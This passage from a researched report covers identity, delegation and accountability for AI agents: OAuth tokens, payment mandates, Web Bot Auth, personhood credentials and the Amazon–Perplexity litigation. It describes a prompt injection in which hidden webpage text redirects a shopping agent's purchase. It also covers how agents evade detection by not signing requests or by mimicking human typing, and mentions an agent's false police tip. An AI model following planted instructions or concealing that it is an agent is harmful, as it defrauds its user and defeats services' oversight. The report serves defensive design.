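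Most of these designs build on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users allow an app to read their calendar. The user logs in to the calendar service and agrees, and the service gives the app a token, a piece of data that the app sends with each request. The app never receives the password, and the service can limit the token to reading. An extension called OpenID Connect adds a second token with information about the user, which lets people sign in to one website with an account from another.

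### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose Ana wants a bicycle helmet by Friday and will pay up to $60. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that covers the first three steps below. The last two steps apply a rule that other designers favour, that an agent can pass on less authority than it has but never more.

1. Ana logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which signs an ID token with information about her.
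2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which can hold an agent ID like those in the previous section.
3. Ana signs a delegation token that lets the agent buy one bicycle helmet for at most $60 before Friday. It contains digests of the other two tokens, so nobody can move it to a different agent.
4. The agent finds a helmet for $48 and passes the order to a sub-agent that specialises in checkouts. The sub-agent's token is narrower: one helmet, from this shop only, for at most $50, within the next hour.
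5. The sub-agent shows the shop the whole chain. The shop checks the signatures and expiry times, checks that the sub-agent's limits fall within Ana's, and checks that a $48 helmet falls within both. Then it accepts the order.

If a malicious webpage persuades the sub-agent to buy a $500 gift card, the shop should refuse. South and colleagues want the seller to store the card details securely and enforce the spending limit. If Ana had instead typed her card number into the agent's instructions and asked it to stay under $60, the limit would hold only if the agent obeyed.

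This protects Ana only if the shop checks the token. South and colleagues acknowledge that a third party that has to enforce the limits becomes a critical point of failure. A careless shop could accept the gift card order, but the token would help Ana show that the shop had ignored her limit.

South and colleagues describe a looser arrangement for the second agent than the one in step 4. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes in plain English what its user has allowed. The accounting agent replies with a precise version, such as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in one dataset, which the user or the first agent approves. This is convenient when two companies' systems use different terms, but it relies on a language model to interpret the limits correctly.

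### An agent that uses its owner's login

Many agents have no delegation token. Ana could log in to the shop in her browser and let the agent take over, and the shop would see only Ana. The agent could then do anything her account allows, including changing the delivery address, reading years of old orders and using any saved card. If she later complained that the agent bought the wrong helmet, the shop's records would show that she bought it herself.

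Businesses take similar shortcuts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities with their own access rights. Another 45.6% use shared keys, so several agents may look like one in the records. The rest let agents use people's credentials.

OAuth doesn't prevent this by itself, because an agent can reuse its owner's token. Otsuka and colleagues describe a fix in which the agent exchanges that token for a new one with separate fields for the user and the agent. The shop can then tell that Ana's agent placed the order, and Ana can withdraw the agent's access without locking herself out.

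Someone could still steal the new token. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares an ordinary OAuth token to cash, because anyone who holds it can usually use it. OAuth already has an optional way to tie a token to a secret key, so that a thief would need both. In September the standard's working group discussed doing the same with signed web requests, which the next section covers.

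The large advantage of the shared login is that it works on almost any website today without the shop changing anything. Under South and colleagues' design, Ana might have to authorise her agent separately at each service, which they compare to setting up a new email program. To buy a $48 helmet, many people will probably choose the shared login even though it is less secure.

### Signed mandates in payments

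Delegation especially matters to payment companies because they have to settle disputes about who approved a charge. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If Ana is present at the checkout, the shop fixes the cart's contents and price, and she signs them. If she wants the agent to buy without her, she signs an intent mandate in advance that sets out her conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and her bank that an agent was involved and whether she was present.

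Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced the following month, deals mainly with the shop's first question, which is whether an automated visitor is a legitimate shopping agent or a malicious bot. The agent signs its requests with a key that Visa recognises, and indicates whether it is browsing or paying. The two protocols therefore produce different evidence if Ana later disputes the charge:

| Signed record | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
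| --- | --- | --- |
| Cart mandate | Ana approved this helmet at this price | Whether the shop delivered it |
| Intent mandate | Ana allowed purchases within certain limits | Whether this helmet was what she meant |
| Payment mandate | The bank knew an agent was involved | Whether the agent chose well |
| Agent's signature under Visa's protocol | The request came from a recognised agent | Whether Ana wanted to buy anything |

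The cart mandate is by far the best evidence, but it requires Ana to look at the cart, which removes part of the reason for having an agent. An intent mandate spares her that step but leaves more room for dispute. If she asked for a "good helmet" and the agent bought a child's size, the shop can show that the order was within her limits, and she can reply that no reasonable person would have bought it for her. As with any digital signature, someone who has taken over Ana's phone may be able to sign a cart in her name.

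More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported Google's protocol when it launched. That shows broad industry interest, but a company can sign up as a partner long before its customers use the protocol to buy anything.

A signed limit could also change who loses a dispute in court. Under the law of agency, which was written for human agents, people can be bound by acts they never authorised if a third party reasonably believed they had. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on appearances. A shop that had checked a $60 limit could hardly claim it believed the agent could spend $600. How courts will apply these doctrines to AI agents is still uncertain. South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer. The judge disagreed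 because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website, which made its ownership clear without a token.

American law on electronic transactions may help customers too. Forty-nine states have adopted a uniform act that sometimes lets a person escape the consequences of a mistake made while dealing with an automated system, if the system gave them no reasonable way to correct it. The act also encourages both sides to agree on security procedures, and South and colleagues suggest that a chain of delegation tokens could serve as one.

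### Proof of a person without a name

Some services don't need to know who Ana is. An online forum may only want to stop one person from running a thousand agents that pretend to be a thousand members. For this purpose, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. It has two defining requirements:

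- **A limit on credentials.** Each issuer gives at most one to each eligible person.
- **Unlinkable pseudonyms.** The holder has a different pseudonym at each service. Services can't connect these pseudonyms to each other, and the issuer can't trace them, even if the issuer and the services work together.

A government could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, so the system doesn't have to use face or iris scans. Adler and colleagues rely on AI being unable to turn up in person with a physical document or break modern cryptography. They prefer to have several issuers so that people can choose one they trust. A person might then hold several credentials, but the total would still be limited.

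Unlike China's system, personhood credentials would let a wholesaler enforce a ban on Li, because she would have the same pseudonym with that wholesaler each time she returned. The wholesaler could also limit the number of requests she makes. But if her agent cheated the wholesaler, the credential would not support a lawsuit, because nobody could match the pseudonym to her name, even under a court order.

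World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, already issues a credential of this kind to people who let a device called the Orb photograph their eyes. Its AgentKit lets them link agents to that credential, so a website can check that a unique human is behind an agent without learning who that person is. A ticket seller could then limit each person to four tickets, however many agents they use. South and colleagues similarly suggest that spaces reserved for humans could admit agents linked to a verified person.

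Adler and colleagues describe personhood credentials as impossible for AI systems to forge, but a person can get a genuine one and hand it over to someone else. In 2023, news outlets reported that buyers in China, where World wasn't offering scans, were getting verified accounts from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The reports don't establish how large this trade was. Vendors already sell registered SIM cards and social media accounts in the same way, so personhood credentials will probably be sold too.

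A credential that people can rent out may still be useful if renting it is expensive enough. Suppose the going rate is $20 and a forum allows one account per credential. A thousand fake members would cost $20,000, compared with about $100 for phone verifications at the British price of 10 cents each. If the renter used each credential at 50 sites, the cost would fall to 40 cents per account, still four times the price of a phone verification. The renter would also still need credentials from a thousand people to create a thousand accounts on any one site.

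However, rented credentials would be harder to find than stand-ins in the Chinese register. The issuer of a personhood credential can't see where anyone uses it, so it can't spot one that is suddenly active on 50 websites in three languages.

### A valid token on a hijacked agent

A delegation token shows what Ana permitted, but the agent may be following someone else's instructions when it uses the token. Otsuka and colleagues observe that current methods authenticate things such as a key or a token, but not the model's instructions or its next action. Suppose a product page contains hidden text telling agents to choose a worthless $59 helmet and send it to a different address. If Ana's agent obeys, every signature is still valid and the order is within her limits. A limit on the delivery address would stop the order, but Ana would have to think of setting one beforehand.

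The damage is still smaller than with a shared login, because the attacker can't get more than $60. South and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating mostly on limits on resources, such as files, accounts and money, which ordinary software can enforce. Limits on tasks are harder to write down. Software can easily check whether an agent may open a folder, but not whether it is "drafting a financial report".

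Agents often reach these resources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. MCP can use OAuth to check an agent when it connects to a server, but Otsuka and colleagues warn that the agent then implicitly gets access to every tool on that server. A request to a tool also carries no verifiable link to the approval that justified it. An agent that Ana allowed to read invoices might be able to delete them, and the record of the deletion might not show an investigator which of her instructions, if any, led to it.

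### What an approval says about intent

Few people will write a list of machine-readable permissions for each task. South and colleagues suggest letting users describe the limits in ordinary language and having a language model translate them into permissions. For example, a user might write that an agent can use the folders for one project but not the financial ones. The model turns this into a precise list of folders, which the user reviews before it takes effect.

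The translation can go wrong in ways a busy user won't notice. For example, the model may include the project's budget if it is in a folder called "planning". South and colleagues concede that longer policies are harder to review, and that an attacker might manipulate the model into writing broader permissions than the user intended. They leave the reliability of this translation to future work. The user's signature therefore proves that they approved the finished list, but is weaker evidence that they understood it.

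The agent could instead ask before each risky step. One version sends the request to the user's phone, so the user doesn't need to be at a computer. But if an agent asked 200 times a day and each request took 20 seconds to consider, answering them would take the user more than an hour a day. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve everything without reading it. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this method can keep up with autonomous agents at all.

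A sensible compromise, which South and colleagues also recommend, is for the owner to approve routine purchases in advance and be asked only about unusual ones. Somebody then has to decide what counts as unusual. If the threshold is too low, the owner gets so many requests that they stop reading them, and if it is too high, the owner has in effect given the agent unlimited permission, much as MJ Rathbun's operator did by telling that agent to respond to comments without asking.

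### What a delegation record reveals

A token that describes a task more precisely also reveals more to its recipient about the person who wanted it done. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline would normally learn only that someone had looked at flights, but a detailed delegation record could also reveal the medical condition, the budget and the job search.

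South and colleagues suggest that a token could include a summary of the agent's goal, so that a website can direct the agent to the right page. This is harmless for a bicycle helmet, but for the flight it would be much better to give the airline only the dates and the passenger's requirements. Even Ana's spending limit is sensitive. If her agent shows its token while still comparing prices, a shop that learns she will pay $60 has less reason to offer her the helmet for $48.

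Another risk is that the identity provider can see which services Ana's agents contact. South and colleagues acknowledge that this could let a company such as Google build a profile of her. They discuss an alternative in which Ana keeps signed credentials herself and shows each shop only the parts it needs. She could also have separate credentials for work and home. These measures reduce what any one company learns, but they make the system more complicated, and a shop may still ask for everything.

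Flanagan points out that a service may not need to identify the agent or its owner, since it can check that somebody has authority to do something without knowing who granted it. That check would be enough for many small purchases that Ana pays for in advance. It would work less well for a loan application, because the lender needs to know whom to pursue if the borrower stops paying.

### Why chains of agents remain unsolved

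Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but that no production-ready standard lets every service in a longer chain trace authority back to a person. They say this is because no widely used token carries a complete chain that others can verify, and because services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions. If Ana's token permits "retail purchases up to $60" and the sub-agent's permits "standard checkout", the shop's software can't tell whether the second permission is narrower. Because of these gaps, the fourth and fifth steps of Ana's purchase are still mostly a plan.

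This is easier to manage within one company, which can define its own terms and trust its own server to enforce them. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, explains that often only the party issuing the tokens enforces the rule against widening authority. An outside shop can't verify from the token that the rule was followed. It may also have no agreement with the issuing company and no particular reason to trust it.

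*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a signed record of each delegation step to the token. The draft's contributors work at Alibaba, Cisco and the identity company Okta, so the idea has some industry support. But anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and most of the work is getting others to agree on it and build it.

Cancelling a chain is difficult too. If Ana changes her mind after her agent has created 20 sub-agents, each with its own token, she needs all of them to stop. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another individual proposal, notes that no existing standard can revoke a whole tree of delegated credentials in under a second. Tokens that expire within minutes limit the damage, but a sub-agent can still place many orders before its token expires.

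### Work at the IETF and NIST

According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), engineer George Fletcher told the OAuth working group in June that he had found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, more than he could process even with Claude's help. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation. Fletcher argued that the group needs something more capable than the present fields for a user and an agent, and worried that the same three people would end up doing all the work.

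The participants disagreed about how much to change. Dick Hardt thought that OAuth lacks the right foundation and was promoting a new protocol, AAuth, which had three deployments. Pieter Kasselman distinguished quick improvements to existing systems from changes to infrastructure that could take nearly a decade. Another participant complained that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem. The group's new charter, adopted that month, explicitly covers agents that act for users.

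*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a more modest proposal also led by Kasselman, describes how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Its contributors include engineers from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. At a separate meeting in June, one supporter of the work said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and that it wasn't clear how they would fit together, according to the published minutes (IETF, 2026). That complaint is reasonable, but reusing standards that companies already run is probably the quickest way to stop agents from using their owners' passwords.

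Standards for recording what agents did are at an earlier stage. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes a trail that would let an investigator reconstruct the path from a user's request to the final act, including every delegation. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session on the subject. The IETF declined in July but held one at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda described an exploratory discussion rather than a working group meeting and barred presentations of draft solutions. Most of the time went to use cases and to what a future group should cover.

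At the same meeting, the OAuth group and a group that works on identities for running software discussed whether an identifier should refer to a program or to one running copy of it. The IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed refer to one running copy. Flanagan reports that engineers have not always been precise about this distinction.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a demonstration project. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, asked the public how agents should prove their authority, how to handle delegation, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's approval. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project was still at the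 planning stage in November. Its main product will be a practical guide, with examples built in NIST's laboratories from commercial technology.

The project will start with agents inside organisations, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. An employer can require every agent to have a registered owner and refuse access to any agent without one. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for a possible later phase, so the first guide won't cover how a shop should handle an order from a stranger's agent, or how a project like matplotlib should handle code from one.

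## Signed web requests and the refusal of unidentified agents

NIST's first guide will leave out agents run by strangers, but websites already receive requests from them. A website has to recognise agents to treat them differently from people, and the usual clues are unreliable. Each web request includes a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software that sent it, but any program can send any string. Internet addresses aren't much better, because unrelated customers of a cloud company can share them. Web Bot Auth, a protocol now in development, adds a digital signature to each request.

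### How a website checks a signed request

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, specify the protocol. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Suppose Ana's shopping agent uses a browser on an AI company's servers and wants to open a page at the helmet shop:

1. The company generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own domain.
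2. When the agent requests the page, the company's software signs the request. The signature covers at least the shop's domain name, the address of the company's keys, and the times when the signature begins and expires.
3. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that screens its visitors, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key for later requests.
4. The shop applies its own rules. It can admit the agent, limit how many pages it opens, or refuse it. It can also reject an unsigned request and ask for a signature.

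The signature format comes from HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general standard for signing web requests that has been approved by the IESG, the body that approves IETF standards. A phone call loses its signature on older networks, but a web request carries its signature with its other data, so the signature should survive if the companies relaying the request don't change it.

Web Bot Auth has no issuer that checks who is signing. Anyone with a domain name can publish a key, much as they can get a free website certificate. A valid signature shows that the sender holds a key published at a particular address. Meunier and Major stress that the signature doesn't reveal who runs the agent, and that the agent could still be harmful or acting without permission.

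The domain usually identifies the operator. If a well-known AI company's domain hosts the key, the shop can be fairly confident that the company's systems sent the request. If the domain is unfamiliar, the shop has to rely on domain registration records, which often lead to a proxy service. An operator that the shop has blocked can also buy another domain. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

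### The company's name instead of Ana's

The signature on Ana's request identifies the company that runs the browser. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that users generally direct what it calls signed agents, while the platform that hosts the browser signs the requests. If a million people use the same platform, the shop sees the same name for all of them.

Ana's name stays in the company's files, as a caller's name stays with the phone company, but Web Bot Auth has nothing like the traceback procedure for phone calls. If Ana's agent cheats the shop, the shop can complain to the company or block its whole domain, which would also shut out the company's other customers.

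Meunier and Major have good reason to leave Ana out. A key tied to one person would let websites track that person, so they suggest keys that represent a company or a role. They also leave delegation tokens to other standards. In one of their examples, a request carries signatures from both Alice's agent and the remote browser it uses. The browser's signature shows that it forwarded the agent's signed request, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

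The signature may also not prove what the agent requested or sent. The minimum version doesn't cover the page the agent asked for or anything it submitted, so someone who sees the signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A minimal signature on Claude's false tip would have pointed the police to Anthropic, but it wouldn't have proved what the tip said. Operators can also sign the contents of a form. The draft doesn't require this because most automated requests only fetch pages, and computing a digest of everything an agent sends would slow it down.

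Stolen keys are another weakness. The operator can remove a stolen key from its domain, but websites may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies. In the draft's example, a copy stays valid for a day.

### Who signs and who checks today

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group published Meunier and Major's proposal as one of its own drafts on 1 September 2026. The draft is not yet a standard and will expire in March 2027 unless the group replaces it or moves it forward. Companies have already adopted earlier versions. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that Cloudflare checks signatures for its customers and that several other bot-detection companies now do so alongside their older methods.

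Wang and colleagues name four agents that don't sign their requests: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet browser, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. Operators that sign requests can still choose which ones to sign.

There seems to be no published figure for how much agent traffic is signed. Fortune (2026) reports the security firm HUMAN Security's estimate that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), summarising the same research, notes that this traffic was still a tiny percentage of both AI-driven traffic and web traffic as a whole. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) puts non-human traffic at more than half of the total, but that includes crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk for search engines or AI training. Counting unsigned agents would be difficult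 because someone would first have to recognise them without a signature.

The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web Bot Auth* (2026), a companion draft, describes a file in which an operator states an agent's identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. Because the operator supplies this information, it is only as reliable as the operator. A rival design called DNSid would give each agent a lasting identity tied to a domain name. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, is advising the project. The group behind DNSid belongs to a company that runs domain registries and could presumably gain from the demand for domain names.

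Not everyone wants agents to have public names. The agenda for the working group's July meeting (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes each to a proposal for anonymous bot authentication and to Meunier and Major's protocol.

### Agents inside a person's own browser

The FCC can propose blocking unsigned internet calls because phone companies are supposed to sign them. Ordinary web browsers don't sign their requests, so a shop that refused every unsigned request would turn away nearly all its human customers. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is automated, human or trying to hide. The shop needs another way to recognize agents before it can refuse unidentified ones.

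This is especially hard when the agent works inside a person's own browser, as Comet and Claude for Chrome do. The requests come from the person's home connection and carry an ordinary browser's user-agent string. If the person is logged in, the shop also receives the usual cookies, small pieces of data that maintain the login.

The agent may still move around the page differently from a person. Wang and colleagues built a website that recorded how visitors behaved, then had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum. Browser details such as fonts and screen size weren't enough to tell the agents apart, and three looked identical on a Mac, but their behaviour was much more distinctive. The agents' pointers jumped to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved across the page. Some agents pasted their text, and those that typed usually left less than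 a hundredth of a second between keys. A program trained on these differences sorted the visits almost perfectly.

The program would probably do worse on a real website. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a task it hadn't seen in training, its score using behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to as low as 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Some of that drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which matters less to a shop than confusing an agent with a person. Adding the browser details kept the score above 0.93. Students are also a narrow sample of internet users. Someone who uses a password manager or assistive software may paste text or jump between fields too.

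Agents can also change their behaviour. Claude normally filled in text fields without typing, but it switched to keystrokes when the researchers told it to. A developer who wanted to avoid detection could slow the typing and make the pointer wander.

Even a very accurate detector can wrongly flag many people if agents are rare. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 visits come from agents, and the detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the human visits. It would flag 100 agent visits and 99 human visits. The shop might accept this if it only asks flagged visitors to solve a puzzle, but not if it refuses to serve them.

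Wang and colleagues also tried Cloudflare's two free controls for blocking AI bots. Six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself; Cloudflare lists it as a verified bot. They also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but those companies' agents kept working in the local browser. The free controls mainly target crawlers, so this did not test everything Cloudflare can do, but it shows that a simple filter can put an agent at a disadvantage for identifying itself.

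### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Perplexity, which makes Comet and runs an AI search engine, has been involved in two prominent disputes over undeclared traffic. One concerned robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated visitors should avoid, though compliance is voluntary. In an August 2025 post, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers" to get around such instructions. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging agents for access to websites, cites the post.

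Signatures could settle only part of such a dispute. A website can verify that a company sent the requests it signed, but the company can always deny sending an unsigned one.

Website owners also have reason to care why software is fetching a page. An owner might welcome a reader's assistant but object to a crawler that collects pages for training, or might object to both because neither brings a human visitor. Wang and colleagues note that Perplexity declares a name, Perplexity-User, for fetching pages at a user's request. A website can apply separate rules to the two kinds of visit only if the software uses such names consistently.

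### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about an AI agent shopping from inside customers' accounts. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's Comet assistant browsed and bought goods while customers were logged in. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

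Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. It argued that it couldn't distinguish Perplexity's assistant from a human customer, and that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also complained that the assistant worsened the shopping experience and put privacy at risk. Perplexity answered that an agent following a customer's directions does the same thing as a person visiting the site in a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

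A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and barred the assistant from customers' accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted that injunction on 4 August. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The judges held that the user is probably the one accessing Amazon, with Perplexity's help, because the assistant depends on the user's directions. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had ruled before on how the law applies to AI agents.

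Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction under two computer-access laws, so it does not establish a general right for agents to go unidentified. The case has gone back to the district court. *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their holding. A different law, or a claim for breach of contract, could still require an agent to identify itself. Amazon can also keep trying to detect the assistant, although the ruling makes it harder to get a court's help.

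Amazon already knew which customer to charge for each order, since the assistant used that customer's account. It wanted to know that software was doing the clicking, so that it could apply different rules. Web Bot Auth supplies that information but not the customer's name:

| How Ana's agent reaches the shop | Does the shop know an agent is acting? | Does it know which company runs the agent? | Does it know whose account it is? |
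| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed request, no login | Yes | Usually | No |
| Ana's logged-in browser, unsigned | Often not | Often not | Yes |
| Signed request with Ana's login | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The last arrangement would serve accountability best, but Amazon's terms discourage it. An agent that identifies itself has to stay out of customers' accounts, while an unidentified agent can use them if Amazon doesn't notice. Websites that want agents to sign their requests will probably have to let agents that sign do more than agents that don't.

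### Limits on actions, whoever performs them

In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026), a founding partner of the firm Public Digital, assumes that services often won't be able to tell whether a human or an agent is using an account, because a login shows only that someone controls it. Loosemore advises services to check an agent's signature and permissions when it provides them. Before any action with serious consequences, they should also apply safeguards that work without this evidence, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt, and a way to undo the action.

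Suppose a shop receives an order from Ana's account for $2,000 worth of bicycles, to be delivered to a new address. The shop can hold any large order to a new address until Ana confirms it on her phone, then send her a receipt and give her an hour to cancel. It doesn't have to work out whether the order came from Ana, her agent, an agent hijacked by a malicious webpage, or a thief with her password. It can let an order for a $48 helmet to her usual address go through without confirmation.

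The confirmation has to reach Ana by a route that the agent doesn't control. Loosemore points out that some agents can operate functions inside mobile apps, and an agent with access to Ana's phone or email might confirm its own order. A fingerprint or face scan would make that harder. Confirmations also take up everyone's time, including that of customers who have never used an agent, and too many would cause prompt fatigue. The method therefore suits rare, costly actions better than routine ones.

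Loosemore's diagram for agents that declare themselves includes the rule "No signature, no entry". A service could enforce this rule on a separate channel for agents, but not on its ordinary website, because human visitors don't sign their requests. If the agent channel has stricter limits than the website, agents will have a reason to use their owners' logins instead. Applying the same limits to both would remove that reason.

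Limits on individual actions don't help much when the problem is volume. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. The objections came from people using AI, not from agents acting on their own, and each person may have been entitled to object. A confirmation screen would stop few of them, and the municipality can't reject a valid objection just because software drafted it. Loosemore acknowledges that Know Your Agent won't solve all of this and that services also need better ways to handle AI-assisted submissions.

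Payments are the most promising use, because a shop can cap the amount and refund a mistake. Loosemore doesn't yet know whether the approach will work for benefits, health, housing or complaints. A police tip form is particularly difficult, because a false tip involves no payment to cap and a witness may have no account through which to confirm a tip. The police could require a verified phone number, but that might also put off a frightened witness with a true tip.

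## Evasion patterns across the cases and what they predict for agents

Spending caps and confirmations limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't show a service who is accountable for the agent. A service that needs to know has to rely on an identifier, and people have found ways around every kind described so far. The table compares these identifiers and ends with three of the schemes for agents.

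| Case | What the scheme identifies | Who issues | Who checks | What happens on refusal | Main evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number plates | A vehicle | A state agency, often through dealers | Cameras and police | Police can stop or tow the car | Unreadable or copied plates |
| Domain names | A web address | A registrar | The registrar, usually lightly | The name stops working | False details, then a new name |
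| Signed caller ID | A phone number and the company vouching for it | The caller's phone company | The recipient's phone company | It blocks or labels the call | Companies that vouch without checking |
| Website certificates | Control of a domain | A certificate authority | The browser | The visitor sees a warning | None needed, since phishers can get valid ones |
| Software certificates | A publisher | A certificate authority | The operating system | The user sees a warning | Certificates in another company's name |
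| SIM cards | A subscriber | A mobile operator | The operator, at activation | The line doesn't work | Cards registered to strangers |
| Companies | A company and its owners | A company register | The register, banks and company-formation firms | No company or no account | Nominees and shell companies |
| China's agent system | A verified person behind an agent | The State Information Center | Services that ask for proof | The agent's call fails | Stand-ins, as its designers expect |
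| Delegation tokens | A user, an agent and its permissions | An identity provider and the user | The shop | The shop declines the order | Using the owner's login instead |
| Web Bot Auth | The domain behind a web request | Nobody; operators publish their own keys | The website or its screening company | The site blocks or slows the agent | Not signing |

Refusal works best when the evader can't replace what they lose. A phone company that the FCC removes from its database loses access to most American phones, while a phisher who loses a domain name buys another.

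Evasion also changes as the checks improve. If nobody checks, people can leave the identifier off or invent their details. Once an issuer compares their documents with official records, they have a reason to pay a stand-in for the use of a real name. Agents are mostly still at the stage where nobody checks, so a count of today's evasions would probably understate how common stand-ins will become.

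### Missing identifiers and false details

When a New York driver covers a number plate, the speed camera records an offence but can't link it to the car. The driver still risks being pulled over by an officer who sees the covered plate. An AI agent can break the link to its actions by not signing its requests. Nobody can pull it over, and a missing signature isn't suspicious on a website whose human visitors don't sign their requests either.

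The problem is greatest with agents that people run themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, so there is no company between the model and the internet that could add a signature or switch the agent off.

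False details break the link from the agent to a recorded principal, as with the domain registrant who claimed to live at 1 Mucky Road, Mucksville. People who invent details in bulk tend to make mistakes. Nosyk and colleagues cite research on .eu domains showing that attackers in three campaigns gave combinations of street address and country that don't exist. An agent could fill in thousands of forms without making that mistake, so checks that look only for implausible entries will catch less. A check against official records would still catch an invented person.

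### Stand-ins and stolen credentials

A nominee director with a valid passport is a stand-in owner. The record identifies a real person, but not whoever gives the orders. Agents make stand-ins more useful because one person can answer for many agents. Someone who sells a registered SIM card has to buy another before selling again, while a stand-in who passes China's face scan once can link any number of agents.

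Stand-ins may also know less when agents are involved than in the other cases. A car's keeper often knows who borrowed it, but someone who scanned their face for a recruiter two years ago may never have heard of the agents now running in their name. Finding the stand-in may therefore not help to find the recruiter.

Copied credentials break the link between an act and its agent by pointing to the wrong agent. Mr X in Birmingham received eleven penalties because another car carried his plate number. Digital signatures prevent the simplest copying, but a thief who gets the secret key can use it on a thousand machines in several countries while the genuine agent keeps working. Drivers whose plates were cloned could use the photograph to show that the other car was not theirs, for example because it had no sunroof. The owner of a copied key has no such photograph, and the thief's orders carry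 valid signatures.

If the thief instead steals identity papers and uses them to register new agents, the break is between the recorded principal and the person in charge, because the victim is an unwilling stand-in for the thief.

### Careless issuers, lenient jurisdictions and discarded identities

Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls its highest level of attestation without checking whether its customer had the right to use the numbers. A careless issuer like this breaks the link to a recorded principal because nobody has verified the record.

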